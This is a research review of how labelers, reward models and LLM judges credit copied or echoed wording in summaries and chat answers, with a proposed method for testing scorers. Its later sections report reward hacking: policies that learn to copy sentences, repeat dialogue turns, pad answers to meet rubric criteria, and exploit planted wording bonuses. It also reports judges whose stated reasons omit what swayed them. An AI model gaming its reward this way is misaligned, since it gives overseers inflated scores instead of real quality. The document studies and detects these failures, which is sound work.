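The experiment used two datasets. TL;DR contains Reddit posts, each with a summary by the person who wrote the post. CNN/Daily Mail contains news articles with highlights from the news sites. Researchers call these human-written summaries reference summaries. The model was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It read up to 500 tokens of a post or article and wrote up to 75. Training worked as follows:

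1. The model writes four summaries of a document, and a labeler hired through the company Scale AI picks the best one.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these choices.
3. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that its summaries get higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.
4. Labelers compare summaries from the changed policy, and the researchers retrain the reward model on all the labels so far. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.

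The main model for each dataset was trained on 60,000 labels, and this training did not use the reference summaries. Nothing in the model's design favored copying, but the finished models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news.

The models were selective about what they copied. On news, the model's summary began with the article's first three words 77.6% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a label and a colon, such as "Winner:". The Reddit model almost never copied an opening such as "hi" or "so". But the original GPT-2 model also skipped these openings, so Ziegler and colleagues could not establish that the reward model had learned anything beyond rewarding copying.

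The model copied much less when the researchers first trained it to imitate reference summaries and then applied the same kind of feedback. It copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior a model already shows some of the time, and a model that imitates reference summaries probably copies fewer sentences to begin with.

### What the labelers chose

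The table shows how often labelers preferred the first text in each pair. For each of 1,024 documents, three labelers compared the summaries, and the majority preference counted. The "copying model" is the one trained on 60,000 labels, and the "supervised model" is GPT-2 trained only to imitate reference summaries.

| Comparison | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Copying model over reference summary | 96% | 84% |
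| Copying model over supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Copying model over supervised model with feedback training | 80% | 74% |
| Copying model over the document's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| First three sentences over reference summary | 97% | 89% |

The copying model's wins are partly circular, because labelers from the same company, following the same instructions, supplied its training data. The last row is better evidence of what the labelers liked. They preferred the first three sentences of a document to a person's summary about nine times in ten or more, even though nobody had chosen those sentences to suit their tastes.

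The labelers also chose differently from the researchers. When picking the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, a researcher and a labeler agreed 38% of the time, compared with 61% for two researchers and 25% expected by chance.

### How much of the credit was earned

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers to mark down information that wasn't in the text, but did not mention copying. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset for unsupported statements. The copying model's summaries were accurate 26 times on Reddit and 29 times on news, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model. The supervised model paraphrased badly, often introducing errors by swapping names or merging sentences.

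A rough calculation shows how far accuracy could explain the labelers' choices. Suppose a labeler picks the accurate summary when only one of the two is accurate, and otherwise picks at random. The copying model's win rate against the supervised model would then be 50% plus half the difference between their accuracy rates, or 80% on Reddit and 67% on news. It actually won 97% of the time on Reddit and 80% on news. On that assumption, accuracy accounts for nearly two thirds of its margin above 50% on Reddit and a little over half on news. The rest could come from other real merits, such as covering more of the important points, or from labelers giving credit for copying itself.

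Accuracy does not as easily explain why labelers rejected the reference summaries, which the researchers' check did not include. The second explanation is that labelers looked for copying because it is quick to check. A labeler who finds a summary's sentences in the article can approve it without working out whether a paraphrase is correct. This is plausible, but Ziegler and colleagues did not time the labelers or ask how they worked. Labelers also noticed more than copying. On news, they preferred the article's first three sentences to the copying model's output 60% of the time, though both were almost entirely copied.

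*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up at OpenAI, allows these explanations to be tested on the two datasets separately. The researchers trained and supervised their labelers much more closely this time. On news, these labelers still preferred the first three sentences of each article, giving them 6.23 out of 7 on average and the reference summaries 5.54. Much of that gap came from length, because the first three sentences were 50% longer and covered more. The researchers estimated that they would have scored 5.68 at equal length.

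The researchers then read a sample of 143 of these comparisons. In 20 of them, the labeler rated the opening sentences at least 3 points higher than the reference summary. The reference summary left out a key point of the article in 13 of the 20, and added information that wasn't in the article in 10. News sites write highlights for readers who have already seen the headline, so the highlights work poorly as summaries on their own. The researchers concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable.

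On Reddit, the same kind of copying did badly. One poster asked how to make amends with an intimidating boss after a scheduling mistake. The summary copied from the post's opening sentences included both people's ages and the poster's two jobs, but not the mistake. It scored 7 for accuracy, 4 for coverage and 3 overall. The poster's own summary scored 6 overall.

The preference for copied sentences seems mostly earned on news, though largely because the reference summaries were poor, while much of it seems unearned on Reddit. The 2019 labelers chose the opening sentences over the poster's summary 97% of the time, and better-trained labelers rated such openings poorly. The comparison is not exact, because Stiennon and colleagues had removed very short reference summaries, which tended to be bad. Neither experiment compared a copied sentence with an accurate paraphrase of it, which would be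 needed to measure the unearned part directly.

### What changed in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues changed both the labeling and the training. They collected labels in large batches instead of continuously. New labelers went through paid training, and the researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room and got regular feedback. Before comparing two summaries, they wrote down what each seemed to mean before seeing the post, which exposes copied sentences that make no sense alone. They were paid by the hour, so they earned nothing extra by rushing.

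On a subset of the pairs, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Chance agreement on a pair is 50%, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 2019 ones.

The models were larger, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and the policy started from a model trained on Reddit reference summaries. To measure copying, the researchers found the longest series of word pairs that appears in the same order in both a summary and its source, with gaps allowed, and divided its length by the number of word pairs in the summary. The table compares summaries from before and after training on human feedback. The researchers trained these models only on Reddit posts, so summarizing news was a new task for the models.

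| Summaries | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, before feedback | 49.0% | 48.9% |
| Reddit, after feedback | 53.3% | 46.0% |
| News, before feedback | 59.5% | 56.9% |
| News, after feedback | 64.8% | 51.2% |

Copying rose in the smaller model and fell in the larger one, which also wrote better summaries. After an adjustment for length, labelers preferred the larger model's summaries to the Reddit reference summaries about 65% of the time, so a model could win these comparisons without copying more.

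The new labeling may have caused this, but its effect can't be separated from those of the other changes in the experiment. The 2019 model that started from supervised training had already copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit, even though its labels came from the old process.

The 2020 labelers may still have slightly preferred copying. A rule that always picks the summary with more copying matched their choices 58% of the time for pairs from the smaller supervised model and 56% for pairs from the larger one. For the smaller model, the rule matched the researchers' own choices 62% of the time. The researchers had no reason to rush, so if labelers had been using copying as a shortcut, the rule should have matched the researchers less often than the labelers. More likely, the summaries that copied more were also more accurate. For summaries from the larger model after feedback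 training, the rule matched labelers' choices 53% of the time, little better than chance.

One small test of the reward models comes closer to isolating unearned credit. The researchers compared a post's title with the same title repeated twice, which adds no information. The smaller reward model preferred the single title 84.6% of the time, but the larger model preferred it only 58.4% of the time. Length may explain some of these mistakes, since the reward models also favored longer summaries.

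### Copying as a route to faithfulness

*FEQA* (2020), which introduced a question-answering test of faithfulness, found that summarizers that copy sentences are largely faithful to their sources, while models of that time that rephrased the source often were not. A new method can therefore improve its faithfulness score just by copying more.

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) devised a way to correct for this. They sorted training examples into four groups by coverage, the share of a summary's words that also appear in the source, and trained a separate copy of the same model on each group. Annotators then judged whether the models' summaries were faithful. The four results form a curve that shows how much faithfulness a model can gain by copying alone. A method is a real improvement only if it scores above the curve at its own level of copying.

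The table gives results for Gigaword, a dataset for training models to write a headline from the first sentence of a news article. Loss Truncation is an earlier method that drops training examples with unusually high prediction error. The selector, the new method, takes one headline from each of the four models, keeps those that a trained classifier accepts as faithful, and picks the one with the least copying.

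| Model | Coverage | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the least copied quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Trained on the second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Trained on the third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Trained on the most copied quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| Trained on all examples | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% |

Loss Truncation's apparent gain of almost 4 points in faithfulness over ordinary training is slightly less than copying alone would have produced. At its coverage of 79.6%, interpolating linearly between the nearest points on the curve gives a faithfulness of about 87.8%. The selector is about 2.5 points above the curve. When Ladhak and colleagues replaced its classifier with human judgments, 98% of the chosen headlines were faithful, at a coverage of only 63.6%. Faithful headlines with little copying were therefore available for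 nearly every article, and the difficulty was recognizing them.

This supports a charitable reading of the 2019 labelers. If they couldn't check every paraphrase, copying was a reasonable sign of faithfulness. It was a much weaker sign that a summary covered what mattered, as the post about the boss shows.

The trade-off persists. *BLooP* (2026) describes a method that pushes a language model to reuse word pairs from the source as it writes. The summaries contained less new phrasing but were substantially more faithful, and human raters found them just as readable.

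### How much current models copy

Recent models copy more than people do, but far less than the 2019 models, which copied whole sentences. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, had five open models summarize 35,621 abstracts, mostly from biology and medicine, that researchers had already summarized in about a sentence. In the researchers' summaries, 46.1% of the words did not appear in the abstract, compared with 33.5% (DeepSeek-R1) to 39.9% (Llama 4) in the models' summaries. Of the researchers' three-word sequences, 4.9% came from the abstract, compared with 7.1% to 12.1% of the models'.

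Those differences may partly reflect length. The models' summaries averaged between 29 and 153 words, while the researchers' averaged 25, and a longer summary of a short abstract has more chances to reuse the abstract's words. The study didn't compare models before and after training on human preferences, so it doesn't show whether such training caused the extra copying.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five large models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across all five datasets, the models followed the order of the source more closely than people did and used a less varied vocabulary. A summary can follow the source's order without reusing its wording, so this is only indirect evidence of copying.

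### What LLM judges prefer

No published test seems to have examined whether current LLM judges prefer a copied sentence to a paraphrase with the same content. The available evidence does not suggest a strong general preference for copying. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compare summaries by a language model with those of older programs that only select sentences from the source. The judges frequently preferred the language model's summaries. Tapwal and colleagues attribute this largely to real advantages in coverage and fluency, which could easily outweigh a modest preference for copied wording.

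Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report what they call overlap bias in *Blind to the Human Touch*, but they measured how much a model's summary resembled a human-written summary of the same article, not how much the model copied from the article.

The study used 286 news articles from CNN/Daily Mail and 276 how-to articles from WikiSum, all with human summaries of 95 to 105 words. Models wrote summaries of about 100 words, so length could not explain much of the result. Nine judge models, most with 1 to 12 billion parameters, received the article with a human summary and a model's summary, and picked the better summary. Each judge received every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. The study covered 6,744 model summaries and more than 94,000 judgments.

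The similarity score averaged four standard measures of shared words and short phrases. Ordinary model summaries all scored below 0.55, so to get higher scores, Fang and colleagues also asked models to rephrase the human summaries while keeping their long phrases.

The judges rarely chose the human summary, however similar it was to the model's. All except the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, chose the model's summary more often when the two were less similar. As the summaries became more alike, judges increasingly favored whichever came first or last. Mistral, for example, chose the model's summary less than 25% of the time once the similarity score passed 0.5.

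A summary can have low overlap with a human summary however much it copies from the source, so this doesn't show a preference for text that echoes less. In one of the 2019 examples, about a solar-powered plane stuck in China, the copying model took a sentence verbatim from the article, while the reference summary described the same situation in its own words. The copied sentence contains only 5 of the 15 word pairs in the reference summary's first sentence, so it would count as having fairly low overlap by the measure that Fang and colleagues used.

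The judges' choices may have been right. About half the articles came from CNN/Daily Mail, whose reference summaries often omit key points or add outside information, so a model's summary that differs from a poor reference summary may be better. The study did not check this by asking people to compare the same pairs.

Stronger judges gave the opposite result on other data. When Liu and colleagues used their five models as judges, excluding each model's verdicts on its own summaries, the human summaries won 70% to 95% of comparisons. Human annotators also preferred them, in 66% to 90% of comparisons. These judges were much larger, and they had to rate informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness as well as rank the summaries, while the smaller judges only had to pick the better one.

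## Reward models and what policies learn from them

OpenAI's 2019 summarizers learned to copy because labelers strongly preferred copied sentences. But training can make a policy echo in most of its responses even when the preference for echoing is slight, and a short calculation shows how.

### From a slight preference to a habit

The standard way to turn labelers' choices between pairs of responses into a reward model's scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y), and assumes that

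P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response that leads by 1 point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 points wins 88%. The formula also works in reverse, so a response that wins a share P of comparisons must lead by ln[P / (1 − P)].

Suppose labelers compare pairs of equally good responses, and 60% of the time they choose the one that echoes more of the prompt's wording. The rewards that best fit those choices score the echoing response higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. A response that won 60% of comparisons because it was slightly more accurate would also lead by 0.405, and the reward adds the two kinds of credit together.

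Reinforcement learning then raises the policy's average reward, usually minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model writes a response and π(y|x) is the new probability, training maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β × ln[ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best possible policy, this quantity is the same for every response. If it weren't, moving some probability from a response with a low value to one with a high value would raise the average. Solving for π gives

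π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

The formula divides the reward by β, which is often small. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) used a β of 0.1 for direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the same formula to pairs of responses without a separate reinforcement learning stage. At 0.1, an extra 0.405 of reward multiplies the odds of echoing by exp(0.405/0.1), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the original model echoed in 1 of every 21 responses, the odds rise from 1:20 to 58:20, and the new policy echoes in about 74% of responses.

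These numbers are illustrative, not measured. The table shows how much they vary with the labelers' preference and β, with the starting rate fixed at 1 response in 21.

| Labelers choose the echoing response | Extra reward | Responses that echo, β = 0.5 | Responses that echo, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 51% | 0.04 | 5% | 7% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 7% | 27% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 10% | 74% |
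| 65% | 0.62 | 15% | 96% |

Other differences between responses don't weaken the effect, as long as echoing and non-echoing responses vary in quality in the same way. Every echoing response gets the same bonus, so the odds of echoing still rise 58-fold.

Real training could fall well short of this. Developers normally stop before the policy reaches the optimum. Restating the question also lengthens a response and delays the answer, and if labelers dislike that, they reward echoing less or not at all. The calculation also assumes that the reward model learns the labelers' preference exactly and applies it to every prompt.

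A 60% preference is realistic for some surface features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and LLM judges and found that they favored verbose responses 60.1% of the time and structured ones, such as lists, 89.5% of the time. Those figures don't cover echoing, which has to be measured separately.

### Overlap in three reward models

Shinoda and colleagues come closest to providing one. They tested three reward models for five surface features, including overlap with the prompt, which they defined as the share of a response's tokens that also appear in the prompt. They made three measurements.

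The first test used RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. A reward model that gives credit for overlap should pick the better response more often when that response also has more overlap. In the second test, each reward model scored five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts. The researchers paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one and counted how often the highest-scoring response had more overlap. In the third test, they trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on those pairs and measured the overlap in its new responses. Before training, the model's overlap was 0.27.

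| Reward model | Accuracy when the better response has more overlap | Accuracy when it has less | Winner has more overlap | Gemma's overlap after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2B) | 92.2% | 89.9% | 55.5% | 0.27 |
| FsfairX (7B) | 79.5% | 82.5% | 54.6% | 0.29 |
| INF (70B) | 97.4% | 95.7% | 56.0% | 0.29 |

The differences in accuracy are small, and FsfairX's is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if the model rewarded echoing. Length had a much larger effect on FsfairX, which was right 95.1% of the time when the better response was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter.

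Length probably also hides some of the effect of overlap. Longer responses tend to have lower overlap by this measure, so a reward model that favors longer responses will seem to penalize overlap. When Shinoda and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from FsfairX's scores, its accuracy rose to 86.7% when the better response had more overlap and 86.0% when it had less. This removed the apparent bias against overlap but showed no clear preference for it.

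The winning response shared more words with the prompt in about 55% of pairs, which is weak evidence of a preference for echoing. The responses in each pair were not equally good, and the winner may have shared more words because it stayed on the subject. Some or all of the 5 points above 50% may therefore reflect real relevance.

Gemma's overlap hardly changed, while its responses grew 16% to 26% longer. This doesn't rule out something like the 58-fold example, because the measure is poor at detecting restated questions. In a 300-word answer, a rise from 0.27 to 0.29 is about six extra repeated words, and "How long should I boil a large egg?" has only eight. A policy could produce a change of that size by opening many of its answers with a short restatement, or by using slightly plainer language, since the measure gives "the" as much weight as "egg".

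### Tests that nobody seems to have run

No published study seems to have measured how much a chat reward model's score changes when an answer gains a restatement of the prompt.

The closest evidence is the "Rome" example, which covers one prompt and one reward model, based on Qwen3-32B. A filler opening lowered the score, and according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, so did continuing the answer with a true remark about the Eternal City. The model may therefore score additions to a complete answer lower in general, which would include a restated question.

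Researchers who study biases in reward models tend to look for ones other than echoing the user's wording. Under the grading prompt in *BiasReducer* (2026), a judge must not raise a response's score merely for greater length, formatting, emoji, a confident tone, flattery or hedging. Restating the request isn't on the list, though a general instruction to "judge substance only" might cover it.

The method in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) could help test whether people favor responses that echo their wording. A language model generated features that might matter to people, and GPT-4 labeled which response in each of 15,000 human preference comparisons showed more of each feature. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning when the others were equal. "Restates the user's question" would be easy to add to the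 features. The answer might still be uncertain, because by the paper's own account its estimates for some individual features may be unreliable. Restatement would also probably be hard to separate from relevance and length.

Some reward models take a response's similarity to the prompt as an input. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes one that combines the usual representation of the text with its length, signs of refusal, a toxicity score and the similarity in meaning between prompt and response. A restated question would score very high on similarity. Whether that raises its reward depends on the weight the model learns for similarity and on how the other features affect the result.

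### Scoring an answer without the question

A scorer can reward overlap with the prompt only if the prompt affects its score. A scorer that ignores the prompt gives a restatement of the egg question the same score whether the user asked about eggs or bicycle brakes, so overlap cannot be the reason for that score.

The policy could still learn to echo from a scorer that ignores the prompt. Restating a question makes a response easier to follow without seeing the prompt, so the scorer might give higher scores to responses that begin by stating a problem, whatever the problem is. A policy that learned this style would normally state the user's problem, and so repeat the user's words.

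*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the scores from mathematics reward models depend on the question. These models estimate the probability that a solution is correct, and are trained on solutions marked right or wrong rather than on human preferences. The researchers had a language model write 32 solutions to each question, then altered the reward model's input and recorded how much the score changed.

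Deleting the question generally changed the scores least. Deleting half of the solution's steps changed them more, and leaving only the final answer changed them most. Deleting the question also changed the ranking of the solutions less than the other changes did.

A reward model selected solutions almost as well without seeing the questions as it did with them. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 64.4% on four sets of mathematics problems when it answered each question once. When the reward model picked the best of 16 answers, the average rose to 66.5% if it saw the questions and 66.1% if it didn't.

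These reward models do use the question. When Xu and colleagues paired a solution with a different question, or replaced the numbers in the right one, scores moved more than when the question was missing. The scores apparently depend on whether the question and the solution match. A worked solution usually repeats the important numbers from the question, which would explain both results: removing the question has less effect because the solution contains most of it, but a question with different numbers contradicts the solution.

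This kind of consistency check could reward some echoing. A solution that copies the question's numbers but reasons badly would pass the numerical part of the check. Xu and colleagues measured only the size of each change in score, not its direction, and added no restatements, so their results do not show whether echoing is rewarded. Chat reward models may also behave differently, since an answer such as "Ten minutes" repeats almost nothing from the question.

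### A policy that repeated the conversation

The most direct example of a policy learning to echo comes from *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026). They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B to predict what a person would say next in everyday dialogues, using a second copy of the same model as the judge.

For each conversation, the policy wrote 16 candidate replies. The judge compared each candidate with the person's real reply and gave it two scores from 0 to 1, one for similarity in meaning and one for including all the information in the real reply. Reinforcement learning then favored the candidates with the highest totals.

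The scores rose steadily, reaching about 1.8 out of 2 when the policy could reason before replying and about 1.4 when it couldn't, but the replies got worse. In a blind comparison of 100 replies with what people had really said, annotators chose the untrained model's reply 36.5% of the time and never chose one from a judge-trained model. The average log-probability that the models assigned to the real replies also fell, from −3.56 before training to −4.4 without reasoning and −10.2 with it.

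Gandhi and colleagues list several tricks that the policies learned, including repeating recent turns of the dialogue word for word. The policies also wrote very long replies, needlessly confirmed details from the conversation, asked unnecessary questions, and gave several alternative replies in parentheses. The researchers filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the policy found others.

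The recent turns were part of the prompt, so repeating them is echoing in the plain sense. It is less clear what the judge rewarded. People often reuse each other's words, so a copy of the last turn may well resemble the real reply. The second criterion also encouraged the policy to include as much as possible, because it measured only whether the real reply's information was present. A policy that can't predict the reply can repeat everything said so far, which might cover that information. The judge may therefore have given credit for overlap with the real reply rather than with the prompt.

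The study doesn't report how often the policy repeated turns, or how much the repetition added to its score. It found that all the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was too expensive to use in training. The small judge had looked acceptable beforehand because its scores on both criteria correlated above 0.5 with Claude's, which correlated above 0.5 with human ratings. As with relevance labels, reasonable agreement did not show how easily the judge could be misled.

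### Credit for being on the topic of a criterion

A policy can also learn to match a rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, each with its own list of weighted criteria. A judge decided which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weighted share met.

The researchers trained the policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and separately with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models then checked the same responses against the same criteria. If the training judge marked a criterion as met and all three frontier models disagreed, the researchers counted that as an error by the training judge.

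With the weak judge, a growing share of the policy's gains was false. Of the medical criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, the panel rejected 39% early in training and 65% at the end. For science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits across all the runs and had language models sort them by cause. In 21.1% of them, or about 11,300, the judge had checked only whether the response was on the right topic, not whether it made the precise claim. An example would be a judge crediting a response with explaining when to see a doctor when it said only that knowing when is important. In the largest group, at 32.9%, the criterion had several requirements and the response met only some of them.

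Topical matching resembles echoing but differs in two ways. A response can be on the topic of a criterion without using any of its words, and the researchers did not measure shared words. The policy also had no access to the rubric during training. It could repeat the user's question, but it could learn what kind of content the criteria tended to require only from the rewards.

The policy also did not learn to specialize in topical matching. Training produced more wrong credits of every kind, and topical matching's share of them barely changed. That share was about the same for the two judges, even though the weak judge made roughly seven times as many errors.

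A rubric can also reward a mere mention even when the judge makes no error. Criteria such as "The response discusses treatment options for X" made up 3.3% of the weight in the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed. In the run with the stronger judge, the share of these criteria that the policy met rose from 35.0% to 58.4%. For criteria that required a specific statement, the share rose from 21.1% to 33.7%. The policy's responses also nearly tripled in length. They covered more of the listed topics, but when the frontier models rated them without the rubric, the average rating for relevance fell from 5.91 to 4.82 out of 7.

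### How quickly a policy finds a bonus for words

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which biases a judge has. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting them. Their system, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's score:

reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature in the response and 0 otherwise. The ordinary score runs from 0 to 1, so the bonus equals half that range. The system records the two parts separately, so the researchers can see when a policy starts optimizing for the bonus.

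The researchers trained Qwen3 4B with four kinds of bonus on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus. The table gives the training step at which this began, defined as the point where the bonus was clearly inflating rewards and the feature it rewarded had become common among top-scoring responses. The researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds, and the table shows the most frequent result, with the full range in parentheses.

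| Planted bonus | Dataset | Onset | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or reassuring closings | HealthBench | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| "Feel free" closings | HealthBench | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| "Empower" and related words | VerInstruct | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| Three-part structure | VerInstruct | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

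The policy found the bonuses for particular words early, and then exploitation spread quickly. On HealthBench, the share of top-scoring responses with the "feel free" wording rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. A smaller bonus of 0.3 delayed the onset of exploitation from step 91 to step 133 but did not prevent it.

The policy that had learned to write "empower" also did worse on a test of instruction following, scoring 27.3, compared with 33.3 for the policy trained on VerInstruct without a bonus. It did slightly better on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares responses, scoring 9.5 compared with 8.5.

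These words were fixed in advance, whereas the words rewarded by a bonus for echoing change with every prompt. The experiment is therefore evidence about how policies respond to a bonus for wording, but not about echoing. A policy can learn to write "empower" from a few examples that happen to contain the word, but to exploit a bonus for echoing, it must learn the more general rule of copying from the prompt.

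Two of the findings nevertheless suggest that a policy would quickly learn to echo if echoing were rewarded. The odds ratio in the table compares how often good and bad responses showed the feature in the first 60 steps, and a ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses. Policies took longest to learn features with low ratios, probably because ordinary training was discouraging them. Good answers tend to share words with the question, so echoing may start with a ratio above 1. The pattern rests on only six runs, and "empower" doesn't fit it exactly, since it had the highest ratio but was learned third.

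When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3 4B produced the required words every time but the three-part structure only 66% of the time, and the structure was also the slowest to spread after its onset. Restating a question is easy for a language model. Echoing is also not rare, unlike the features in the two runs without exploitation, which were rare for the type of task.

### Finding the habit in training logs

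Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads a run's logs and estimates when exploitation began. It sees the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the size of the bonus or which responses received it. The agent compares early responses with late ones, proposes a shortcut, counts how often the shortcut appears at different steps, and searches more closely around the point where the count rises.

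The better of the agent's two versions missed the reference onset by a total of 120 steps over the six runs. General-purpose coding agents with the same logs missed by 198 to 420 steps. A simpler monitor that judged sampled steps one at a time raised no alarm in three of the runs. On the two runs with planted words, the agent chose step 132 instead of 116 and step 86 instead of 91. It cost about 5 cents a run, compared with about $1.50 for the coding agents that used the two more expensive Claude models.

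All six runs contained a shortcut, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Echoing could also be harder to find than "empower". A simple count can reveal a word that spreads through thousands of responses, but the words an echoing policy repeats change with the prompt, such as "egg" in one response and "warranty" in another. The agent would have to think of comparing each response with its prompt. It could do this, since it has both texts and can write programs to analyze them, but nobody has tested it on such a case.

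### Does echoing come from pretraining?

A chatbot that repeats its users' words may have learned to do so in pretraining rather than from rewards. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a text, and words that have already appeared in a document tend to recur. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) compares models before and after training to follow instructions.

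One study had language models write the next turn for one of the speakers in dialogues from English-learning material, film scripts and radio interviews. It tested eight sizes of Gemma 3 and Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. One measure was the share of words in the new turn that had not appeared in the previous turn.

In 79% of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the model reused significantly more of the previous turn's words than the human speaker had. Pretrained versions generally reused more than instruction-tuned ones. Blevins and colleagues suggest that models match their context mainly because pretraining teaches them to continue a text consistently, and that instruction tuning encourages them to add something new.

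Names were an exception. Instruction-tuned models repeated proper nouns from the previous turn more often than people did, while pretrained models were closer to the human rate. This is the only result in the study that fits the idea that later training increases echoing. The repetition isn't necessarily unearned, since repeating a name can keep a reply clear.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of preference training, because instruction tuning also includes imitation of sample responses. The task also differed from ordinary chatbot use, since the models were continuing a conversation between two people in at most 40 tokens rather than answering a user's question. A restatement at the start of a long answer would therefore hardly have shown up.

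Shinoda and colleagues' before-and-after comparison isolates the effect of preference training better, since the two versions of Gemma differ only by DPO. Overlap rose by at most 0.02. But the starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so any echoing it learned then would be part of the 0.27.

Pretraining may also affect reward models, because a reward model can keep some preferences of the pretrained model it was built from. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had ten reward models score single words as answers to questions about the best, greatest or worst thing. More common English words scored higher in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". After adjusting for positive words being more common in general, the effect remained in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". A word's presence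 in the prompt might raise its reward in a similar way, because a pretrained model also gives higher probability to words that have already appeared, but the study did not test this.

The formula for the trained policy accounts for both sources because it multiplies the original model's probabilities by a factor from the reward. In the illustration, a model that echoed in 1 of 5 responses after pretraining would end up echoing in about 94% of them, compared with 74% for one that started at 1 in 21. With no extra reward for echoing, both would keep their starting rates.

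## Testing a scorer for sensitivity to echoed words

Anyone who can submit texts to a scorer and read the scores can test it for unearned credit by changing only the echoed words and checking whether the score changes. The test works for a search ranker, a reward model, an LLM judge or a person.

### Why a correlation proves little

Even a perfect scorer would fail the easier test of checking whether texts with more of the prompt's words get higher scores. Suppose 50 of 100 passages answer their queries, and the query's main words appear in 40 of those 50 and in 10 of the other 50. A perfect scorer accepts only the 50 answers, which are 80% of the passages with the words and 20% of those without them. This 60-point gap appears even though the scorer gives no credit for the words themselves.

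The choice of method can greatly affect the estimate. When Reber and colleagues estimated the effect of length on several leading reward models, plain averages gave much larger effects than edited copies of the same responses. The researchers suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of comparing plain averages.

An experiment is needed even when an LLM judge explains its verdicts, because the explanations can omit what influenced them. In *The Silent Judge*, Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of responses with invented labels, such as "Expert" or "LLM" for the author and 1950 or 2025 for the date. The labels shifted the verdicts, but the judges' explanations almost never mentioned them and cited the content instead.

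### The two-by-two design

A better test independently varies whether a text gives the answer and whether it repeats the prompt's words. The table shows four replies to "How long should I boil a large egg?" and their average scores on a scale from 0 to 3. The scores are invented for illustration.

| | Neutral sentence | Echoing sentence |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | "It is important to remember that some things in life take practice." (0.2) | "It is important to consider how long a large egg should boil." (0.8) |
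| Answer | The same sentence, then "Ten minutes." (2.3) | The same sentence, then "Ten minutes." (2.5) |

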